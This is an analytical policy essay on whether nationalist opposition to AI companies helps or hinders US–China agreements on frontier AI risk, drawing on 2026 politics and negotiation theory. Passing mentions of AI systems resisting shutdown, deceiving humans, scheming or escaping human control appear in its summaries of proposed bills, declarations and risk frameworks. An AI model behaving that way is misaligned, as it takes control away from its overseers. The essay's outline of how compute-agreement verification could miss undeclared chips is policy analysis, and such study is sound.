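# Does nationalist opposition to AI help or hurt international coordination on frontier risks?

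## What counts as nationalist opposition to AI, and what would coordination involve?

Nationalist opposition to AI is resistance to AI companies, or to AI development itself, that its supporters justify by their nation's interests or independence. In the United States it comes mainly from the political right, where populist and nationalist politicians have turned against the companies in the name of the American people. Governments have begun to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems, and in September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the subject. Any resulting agreement would need domestic political support. Hostility to the companies could make it easier for governments to agree to limits on AI, but it could also come with hostility to China or to foreign inspectors that rules such limits out.

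### Populism, nationalism and sovereignty

Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people. Nationalism is politics that puts the nation's interests and independence first. *Populism and nationalism* (De Cleen, 2017) describes populism as an up/down opposition between a large powerless group and a small group that holds power illegitimately, and nationalism as an in/out opposition between members of the nation and everyone else. The Occupy movement's claim to speak for the "99%" against the "1%" was populist but didn't rely on the idea of a nation. A minister who shields the country's biggest chipmaker from foreign competitors without opposing any elite is a nationalist but not a populist.

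Sovereignty framing presents an issue as a question of whether a country is ruled by its own people or by companies, foreign states and international bodies. Anyone can use it, including a cloud company's lobbyist who tells senators that no foreign inspector should enter an American data centre, perhaps only to protect trade secrets. Nationalists can also argue without it, for instance by supporting chip factories because they bring jobs home.

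Brubaker (2020), in *Populism and nationalism*, objects to separating the two too sharply. Brubaker argues that "the people" evokes the common folk, the sovereign citizenry and a bounded community all at once, and that populists exploit the ambiguity. That seems right about speeches. A politician who attacks "globalist" tech billionaires places them both above the people and outside the nation. The distinction is still worth keeping because populism and nationalism have different consequences for a treaty. Resentment of an elite is not in itself a reason to refuse a deal with Beijing. Destradi and Plagemann (2019), in *Populism and International Relations*, treat populism as a "thin" ideology that attaches to thicker ones such as nationalism, socialism or religion. They compared populist leaders in India, Turkey, Venezuela and the Philippines with the governments before them, and found that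 populists were not, as such, less willing to engage with the world.

### Companies, rivals and international bodies

Nationalist opposition to AI can target AI companies, rival states (chiefly China), international bodies, or any combination of these, and it is easy to mistake one target for another. One senator might want to break up the AI companies but readily support a limit agreed with China if American inspectors could check compliance. Another might attack the same companies for selling chips to China, partly out of hostility to China itself. A third might accept an agreement between two governments but reject the same terms from a United Nations agency. All three might criticize Silicon Valley in the same words, but a negotiator would need to know that they differ in which agreements they would accept.

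A nationalist government can also favour AI companies, as the Trump administration mostly has. De Cleen notes that radical right parties usually leave business leaders out of the "elite" they attack, and often treat them as central to national prosperity. When Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, the White House listed 16 business leaders in the delegation, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the trip, according to an account from Fudan University. Export controls on advanced chips were then an unresolved issue between the two countries. A nationalist who equates the nation's interest with its companies' sales may therefore be softer on a rival country than one who distrusts the companies.

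### Why one country's rules are not enough

Frontier risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts the dangers of advanced AI into four kinds. People could lose control of systems that pursue their own goals. Malicious or careless users could cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. Great powers could go to war over AI. An authoritarian regime could use AI to make its rule permanent. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development, and they rate the danger higher than many experts do.

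Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), people anywhere can run it, and US law does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Barnett also co-wrote that paper, whose four authors are all from the same institute, and the figures are rough guesses from 2025. The argument holds even if they are well off, because a country that pauses alone gains only as much time as it was ahead.

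### A ladder of coordination

States can do many things about this short of a treaty. Roughly from weak to strong:

1. Talks. Officials exchange views and commit to nothing. Even this can misfire. At a US–China meeting in Geneva in May 2024 the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, a "mismatch" in the words of Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Two years later, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the coming round as the first official one devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.
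2. An incident hotline. Each side can warn the other about an accident or attack before the other draws the wrong conclusion. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced such a channel for "SI incidents", SI being "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the same channel for "AI incidents", as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records.
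3. Shared red lines. The parties promise never to do some named thing. An older example is the protocol that forbids the use of laser weapons designed to blind people. Scher and colleagues point out that its wording does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or building one by accident.
4. Export controls among allies. Friendly states agree to withhold chips, or the machines that make them, from a third country. During the Cold War a Western committee known as CoCom did this to the Communist bloc, and its lists included semiconductors.
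5. A compute agreement. States limit, report or inspect the chips and data centres that train or run advanced AI.
6. A treaty halting some development. States forbid a class of AI system, and perhaps the research that leads to it, until they agree that it is safe to go on.

By late September 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed to the first two. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit that month produced no formal AI agreement. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a government also needs agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow through. Without them, a leader's endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process".

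Export controls are hard to place on this ladder. They rank above red lines because they require a lot of the states that join, which give up sales and have to police their own exporters. But those states are cooperating against China rather than with it. A politician who detests China can comfortably support the controls, which may give Beijing a reason to build its own chips faster. The same licences and chip records could later support a compute agreement that includes China, though whether that happens depends on politics.

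### How a compute agreement would work

The United States and China have signed no compute agreement, so any account of how one would work has to draw on proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. It describes an international AI agreement as having rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of verification, which let each party check that the others comply. The draft by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to follow from start to finish, though its limits are far stricter than a first agreement would need.

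The first of the two things the draft counts is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone may train freely below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas developers can calculate the number of operations in advance.

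It also counts hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility. This limit would slow anyone who tried to break the ban using undeclared chips. Running at a realistic half of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they reach 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

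States do the reporting, so each government has to find out what clusters its companies own. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, it registers these clusters with a new technical body, listing their location, chip type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving chips. It also reports every training run above 10²² operations before the run begins, and provides the code and supervised access to the data.

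Inspection affects sovereignty most directly. Before a facility could start a monitored run, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve it in writing. Verification at declared sites could combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check whether the results match. Some of this needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), note that inspectors with access to the buildings could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. For undeclared sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours.

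If one party suspects a breach, it notifies the other, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. An executive council can then demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action to stop the dangerous work. But the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both consent, so as written, either could block a challenge inspection on its own soil or a penalty against itself. Each country's reason to comply would be that the other's intelligence service could catch it cheating, and the other would then resume building.

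Undeclared chips are the weakest point technically. Tracking new chips looks feasible, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it could match 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies would surely do better, but satellites reliably spot only data centres with more than roughly 10,000 H100s, and the size that matters keeps shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁴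 operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years and fall below the monitoring threshold. They therefore propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, which moves the draft from the fifth rung to the sixth.

Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis. Nationalist opposition would affect an agreement like this one through those frictions, regardless of what engineers can build.

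### What would count as help or hurt

Nationalist opposition helps coordination if it makes a deal between states more likely, stricter or more durable than it would otherwise be. It hurts if it does the reverse, or if it speeds up the AI race, in which each side takes less care for fear that the other will get ahead. These effects can conflict. Pressure at home might push a president into a quick agreement on a hotline while making foreign inspectors politically unacceptable, so that some deal becomes more likely but a strict one less likely. In such cases the effect on stricter agreements should weigh more, since a hotline doesn't limit what either side can build. Domestic victories, such as a county blocking a data centre, count only if they change what governments can agree to or how fast they race.

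## Who are the nationalist opponents of AI companies, and what do they want?

In September 2025 the National Conservatism Conference, a yearly meeting of the American nationalist right, gathered in Washington, and nearly every speaker was suspicious of the technology industry. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, urged populists to treat AI developers "as betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Hours later he confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, who had just compared tech founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller called the industry "globalist, secular, liberal" and accused it of wanting mass unemployment. Other speakers were milder, and some thought AI could do good under proper control.

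Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, attacked the argument that the United States must build AI quickly to beat China. In his view, Americans who accept that argument must give up everything else they value, including a happier future for their children. He also wanted conservatives to learn from labour unions. American politicians usually cite the fear of losing to China as their reason for not slowing down, so a nationalist who rejects it has one less reason to oppose limits. But Toscano didn't call for an agreement with Beijing.

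Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the podcast "War Room", gave the closing remarks and doubted that Silicon Valley was loyal to the country. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon reduced the issue to "Who controls the country?" and asked whether "the tech bros" or the American people would be in charge. This is an argument about national sovereignty in which the threat is a domestic company rather than a foreign power.

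### Divisions on the right

These opponents are one faction among several. In January 2026 the White House correspondent Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention (Perrotta 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Technology investors, led by Marc Andreessen, want faster development. The other three coalitions have united against the investors: populists worried about jobs, national-security conservatives worried about Chinese influence, and pro-family groups worried about chatbots' effects on children.

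Belonging to that alliance reveals little about a person's views on foreign policy. National-security conservatives have a standing reason to distrust a deal with Beijing, but parents whose complaint is that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide do not, and they may not care much which agreements the United States signs.

Trump is a nationalist on the other side of the argument. At the United Nations in September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and promised to keep America's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He and Bannon both appeal to the American people's right to rule themselves, but Bannon thinks the companies threaten that right, while Trump was warning against international control.

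### Two documents about domestic rules

In March 2026 a much wider coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, organised the effort, and the coalition wrote the text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Bannon signed it, as did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have now signed.

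Its 33 principles include a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signers also oppose systems that can improve themselves or resist shutdown, reject government bailouts for AI companies, and want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

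The declaration doesn't mention China or a treaty, and it leaves open how a prohibition would bind a laboratory in another country. That omission probably made the coalition possible. Bannon and Rice can agree that an American company shouldn't build something it can't switch off, but they would have had a harder time agreeing on a statement about China. The long list of signatures is therefore weaker evidence of support for an international agreement than it looks.

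In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, signed a letter asking the president to make companies submit their most powerful models for testing and government approval before release. Axios published extracts in *Scoop: 60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. Humans First, the conservative group that organised the letter, compared such models to nuclear systems and aircraft. The signers objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public and argued that "America First" meant protecting Americans first.

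Their request went further than the White House wanted, as even the officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. The demands Axios quoted all concern domestic policy, but mandatory vetting would also force the US government to build the kind of testing agency that the Asia Society's roadmap calls for.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute brought the left and right wings of this opposition together again at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day of speeches in Washington on 15 September 2026. The previous weekend, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had promised in a long essay to rein in development of the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI had quickly endorsed it. The day before the assembly, Trump dismissed fears for humanity's survival as "a hoax". Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit the following week.

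Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, spoke before Bannon. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. Five days later, Sanders (2026) repeated the appeal on Substack and added a ban on superintelligence. He described the treaty as Trump's chance to make "the deal of the century" and compared it to the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

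*AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon took the stage next and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He then called for nearly the opposite of Sanders's policy on China. Bannon said the United States should "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party that same day, before turning to regulation at home. He wanted "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

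Sanders and Bannon made nearly the same criticisms of the companies. Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon accused the same people of wanting to "socialize all the risk" while keeping the profits, and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But Sanders wanted Congress to legislate, while Bannon preferred an order from Trump because legislation would take too long.

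Their disagreement about China follows from what each thinks the danger is. Sanders fears the technology itself. A system that escapes human control is as dangerous in Hangzhou as in San Francisco, so Xi has his own reasons to want a limit. Bannon fears the technology too, and talks of "the bottomless pit abyss" of its downside, but he also fears the Chinese government having it. Someone with both worries could reasonably want to cut China off first, so that the United States could regulate its own companies without falling behind. On that logic the quarantine replaces an agreement, and it works only until China can make its own versions of what it is barred from buying.

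On that stage, Bannon asked only for a quarantine, but a politician could ask for both a quarantine and a treaty. Western governments kept up the CoCom embargo on the Soviet bloc while the superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. A few American conservatives come close to asking for both. Steinhauser, who signed the May letter alongside Bannon, wrote in the *Washington Examiner* two weeks before the assembly that Trump and Xi should reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal and "end the reckless competition". Conservatives therefore disagree about China with one another as well as with the left.

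Republican leaders in Congress kept their distance from both men. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that lawmakers might need to set some guardrails, but on the day of the assembly he ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying, "We will lose the race."

### Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders had announced his own legislation on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented the bill on 23 September, during Xi's visit.

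*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill defines this as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

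Another clause covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but show a "precursor characteristic", such as the ability to help design biological weapons or to deceive humans. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the list also includes the capacity to automate AI research, and that the sponsors say in their own press release that existing models can do this. If so, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already run. This is a strong objection to the drafting, though someone who thinks current models are already too dangerous might not see it as a flaw.

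What matters most for relations with other states is that the bill would start the ban and the pause at home without waiting for other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, reject a mandatory pause unless other countries have agreed to one. The new department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar list export controls as another means to that end. The same day, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest step, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wouldn't endorse the ban.

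The bill made little progress. It was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Senate had just blocked even a narrower Republican proposal. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana had asked the Senate to advance the proposal, his AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent.

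After the November elections, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He thought it might attract Republicans. Sanders was still pressing for the full ban in December, when he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

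Sanders is a populist on AI but not a nationalist, because he speaks for the public abroad as well as at home. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," he said when he announced the ban. His earlier bill to halt data centre construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), reflects the same outlook. It would stop exports of advanced chips to any country without laws to protect workers and guard against AI's dangers. China would probably fail that test, but so would many American allies and the United States itself, which the bill assumes lacks such laws.

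If Sanders's campaign helps to produce a treaty, nationalist opposition shouldn't get the credit. Nationalists would contribute by showing Republicans that hostility to the companies isn't only a left-wing cause. Evidence from September 2026 suggests they were doing this in support of domestic rules, and much less in support of a deal with Xi.

### Hawley's two bills

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has put both halves of Bannon's position into legislation. His *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, cosponsored by Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

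A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million a day, as Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains. The tests would assess the risks of loss of control, scheming by the AI, and an adversary turning the system into a weapon. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, which could include nationalising the most advanced systems. Few Republican senators would propose that for any other industry. Legisletter lists no action on the bill since Hawley introduced it in September 2025 and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

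Hawley had already introduced his China bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, in January 2025, days after a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shook American technology shares. The bill would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, and would bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI or doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Read literally, the import ban could make it a crime to download a DeepSeek model.

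One bill's testing programme would give Washington experts it could use in any talks, but the other bill's research ban could hinder those talks. American and Chinese engineers would have to work together on the devices that verify a compute agreement, and without an exemption from the ban the Americans might be breaking the law.

### Europe: Brussels, American firms and national champions

Europe's nationalist parties are mostly not the fiercest opponents of the largest AI companies, even though those companies are foreign. Elon Musk endorsed the nationalist Alternative for Germany in December 2024 and hosted its co-leader, Alice Weidel, for a live conversation on X a few weeks later. The party's main complaint about technology is that the European Union's rules for online platforms are censorship. In Italy, Giorgia Meloni's government discussed buying encrypted communications from Musk's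 company SpaceX in early 2025, and it was the opposition that protested on grounds of national sovereignty. France's National Rally has been warier of foreign firms. Marine Le Pen's 2017 presidential programme would have required companies to store French people's personal data on servers in France.

Mainstream European governments have done more than the nationalists to turn sovereignty into AI policy. They want "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign, mainly American, technology. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The same month Emmanuel Macron told French television viewers to download the chatbot made by the Paris company Mistral instead of ChatGPT. He wanted a French company to have the customers, and neither he nor the Commission was opposing AI as such.

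A government with a national champion has something to lose from strict rules. In November 2023, as the EU was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for frontier general-purpose models and suggested codes of conduct instead. France was home to the start-up Mistral, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, since the final act imposes duties on the developers of such models. Still, their resistance shows how appeals to national sovereignty can work against limits on frontier AI even where no one is racing China. A country trying to catch up may see a cap on development as a way to keep it behind.

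### India: a wish for its own AI

India's government under Narendra Modi is nationalist and wants Indian AI, but it also seeks American investment. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about $1.25 billion that gives start-ups and researchers cheap access to chips. A year later it chose the Bangalore start-up Sarvam to build a national language model. When Modi urged Indians to buy Indian-made goods in September 2025, the minister in charge of AI switched to office software from the Indian company Zoho.

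The Indian government's clearest clash with American AI firms is over payment for training data. In December 2025 a committee it had appointed proposed that AI developers pay compulsory royalties for the Indian works used to train their models, which would cost companies such as OpenAI and Google heavily. Two months earlier, however, ministers had welcomed Google's plan to spend $15 billion on a data centre hub in Andhra Pradesh. India has treated Chinese firms far more harshly. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in June 2020, after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the countries' disputed border.

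India therefore wants more computing power on its soil, with as much of it as possible under Indian control. A compute agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would open those data centres to inspection under a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. An Indian nationalist could object to that without being hostile to AI companies.

### The demands compared

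Of the five main demands in the American debate, only a treaty requires another state's agreement. The United States could adopt the other four alone, although two would achieve much less without help from abroad. The opponents can therefore win much of what they want without bringing an international agreement any closer.

| Demand | Who backs it | Does it need another state's consent? |
|---|---|---|
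| Testing and approval of powerful models at home | Bannon and the other signers of the May letter; Hawley; Sanders and Casar | No |
| Limits on data centres | Sanders; Bannon; voters in the 2026 midterms, who passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them | No |
| Bans on chips and AI technology for China | Bannon; Hawley. Sanders and Casar support export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence in any country | No, but allies that make chips or chip-making machines must cooperate for a ban to work well |
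| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar, permanently; signers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not for a ban within the United States; yes for one that binds developers elsewhere |
| A treaty or other agreement with China | Sanders, for a pause and a ban; Khanna, for inspections and safety standards; Steinhauser, for a verifiable deal | Yes |

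## Does nationalist pressure strengthen or block a negotiator?

A president who wanted an AI agreement with China would have to negotiate it with Xi Jinping and then win support for it at home from some of the people who now attack both AI companies and China. Their opposition could help the president in the talks, because Xi may settle for fewer concessions if he can see that the president has little room to make them. But it could also rule out any deal that both countries would accept.

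### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares a national leader to someone playing at two boards at once. The leader bargains with a foreign counterpart on one board, while on the other the people whose consent the deal needs accept or reject it. They can't amend it without reopening the talks abroad, so they choose between this deal and no deal. Putnam counts any such decision as ratification, whether it is a Senate vote or a trade union's refusal to cooperate with an austerity plan that its government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund.

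A country's win-set is the range of deals that could win approval at home. A deal has to fall within both countries' win-sets, so wide ones make agreement more likely. But a negotiator with a wide win-set is easier to pressure into concessions. Putnam took this second point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to concede. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Schelling also saw that a government that binds itself too tightly may end up with a position the other side can't accept.

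In a simple model, every possible AI deal between the United States and China lies on a scale from 0, where China makes all the concessions, to 100, where the United States does. If China will accept 40 or more, and deals up to 70 are politically acceptable in the United States, then any deal from 40 to 70 would satisfy both countries. If they split the difference, they settle at 55.

Now suppose nationalists in Congress can block anything above 50. The overlap shrinks to between 40 and 50, the midpoint moves to 45, and the United States gets better terms than it would have without them. If they block anything above 35, the overlap disappears and there is no deal, even though both governments wanted one.

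In practice, neither side knows exactly where the other's limit is, and Putnam found that negotiators are often badly misinformed about each other's domestic politics. Suppose the Americans know only that China's minimum is between 30 and 60, with every value equally likely. If the American limit is 70, a deal is always possible. At 50 the chance falls to two in three, and at 35 to one in six. Nationalists who hold out for better terms therefore risk losing the whole agreement, and they may not know how large that risk is.

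Chinese officials would also have to wonder whether an American president could deliver what he promised. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a leader means to keep his word but his own side won't let him. If a government fears involuntary defection, it will ask for more in compensation or won't bother to negotiate. So a strong nationalist bloc in Congress could worsen the terms China offers as well as improve them.

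An agreement can give the United States better terms without being stricter. The scale measures only which side concedes more. If nationalists refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, Beijing will probably refuse American inspectors in return. Both countries would then keep more sovereignty but find it harder to verify each other's compliance. Nationalist pressure makes an agreement stricter only if nationalists want tough inspections in China badly enough to accept the same at home.

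### How anger at the companies could widen the range

People at home compare a deal with having no deal, so they will accept more if having none looks worse. Putnam argues that the less people stand to lose without an agreement, the smaller the win-set. Public anger at AI companies could make having no deal look worse. Suppose the nationalists who would have blocked anything above 35 come to fear what American and Chinese laboratories will build without restraints, and now accept up to 45. Deals between 40 and 45 become possible, where no deal was possible before.

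Anger widens the win-set only among people who see that the danger would remain if the United States acted alone. A voter who believes that Congress can control OpenAI without foreign help has no new reason to want an agreement with Beijing. Another may agree with Steve Bannon that the answer is to cut China off, which makes having no agreement look quite attractive.

AI might also differ from ordinary arms control because many Americans, including some nationalists, want limits on their own AI companies. To them, a cap on how much computation an American company may use for training would be a benefit rather than a concession to China. By contrast, when a government negotiates over missiles, almost everyone at home wants the other side to give up more and their own side less, and hawks and doves disagree mainly about how much to risk ending up without a treaty. In Putnam's analysis, hard-line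 opposition on that kind of issue can only make failure more likely.

Divisions like this can help negotiators, as they did at an economic summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed there to stimulate its economy, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to lift price controls on American oil. Each policy had supporters inside its own government who had been losing the argument. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but posed as reluctant and, in Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed". The supporters got their way because the deal offered their opponents action by the other countries, which no domestic decision could offer.

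An AI agreement could work the same way. Mike Johnson objected that a moratorium would make the United States lose the race. If China accepted the same limits, that objection would be much weaker, and Republicans who dislike AI companies could vote for restrictions they now reject. This is the best theoretical argument that nationalist opposition helps, but it requires nationalists to treat China's consent as part of the solution, which most don't yet do.

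Campaigning can also backfire. Putnam observes that when an issue becomes a public controversy, it often draws in people who are not very worried about failing to reach an agreement, as seems to have happened with the Panama Canal. A president who rallies voters by talking about a foreign threat may look resolute abroad but then find that those voters won't accept a compromise.

### Why a hawk's signature carries weight

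So far this section has treated the president as a go-between with no reputation of his own. In the politics of war and peace, a hawk is a leader who prefers pressure and confrontation, and a dove is one who prefers compromise. The hawk's advantage is that a leader known for being tough on a rival can more easily win support at home for a deal with that rival.

The standard example is Richard Nixon, who had made his name as an anti-communist and announced in 1971 that he would visit Communist China. *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* (Wright, 2026) quotes Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, as saying that "only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon," could have done this and got away with it.

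*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) sets out an explanation that the economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi offered in 1998. Leaders know more about foreign affairs than voters do, partly because they see secret intelligence. When a dove proposes a deal, voters can't tell whether the facts support it or the dove simply likes deals. Hawks dislike deals, so if a hawk proposes one, the facts probably do support it.

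*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) presents a mathematical model of this problem for arms control treaties. In the model, a politician values an outcome at (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f), where m is the share of its resources that the politician's country spends on its military and f is the share that the rival spends. The first term, 1 − m, is what remains for use at home. The second is the country's advantage over the rival, multiplied by g, which is how much the politician cares about that advantage. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

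Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the United States spends 20% and its rival 10%, and a treaty would halve both. If the rival cheats, it stays at 10% while the United States drops to 10%. With g at 0.9 for a hawk and 0.4 for a dove, the formula gives these values:

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
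| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

The hawk is better off with the treaty only if the rival complies, and so won't sign without good reason to expect that. The dove is better off either way, because the savings at home matter more to a dove than the lost advantage. Voters can therefore treat the hawk's signature, but not the dove's, as evidence that the rival will comply. In the model, only a moderate hawk can use this credibility, because a president who is too hawkish won't accept any treaty that the rival would sign.

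The most convincing supporter of an AI treaty with China would be a China hawk who likes AI and dislikes restrictions on it. That is closer to Donald Trump's position than to Bannon's. Support from nationalist opponents of AI would be less convincing because they already want restrictions at home. Bernie Sanders's bill would restrict American companies without waiting for China, so voters could learn little about China's good faith from his support for a treaty. Bannon is a China hawk, but he also wants American companies restrained whatever China does, so a sceptic could suspect him of backing a treaty mainly for its effect at home.

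### The experiment on voters

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested whether voters reason this way. In spring 2017, they had 1,200 American adults read about a fictional president in 2027 who faced a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. They randomly varied whether the president was known as a hawk or a dove and, separately, whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. In half the stories he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing.

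*Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020), the two researchers' summary of their own experiment, reports that withdrawing raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points but of a hawk by only 12. Participants then learned how China had reacted. If China exploited the gesture, both kinds of president lost approval, the dove much more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval while the dove still lost some. Participants were more confident that the policy served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

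The 23-point gap is large, but the hawk's advantage was mostly a smaller penalty. Even the hawk lost support at first, and gained it only when China cooperated. The experiment also tested a one-sided withdrawal, which is riskier than a treaty with inspections, so both penalties might be smaller for a real AI agreement.

Real voters may also pay less attention than participants who have just read a description of the president. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center poll from December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, in which 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. When so few people follow the details, a treaty's fate depends heavily on what senators and other prominent politicians say about it.

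### What doves have to pay

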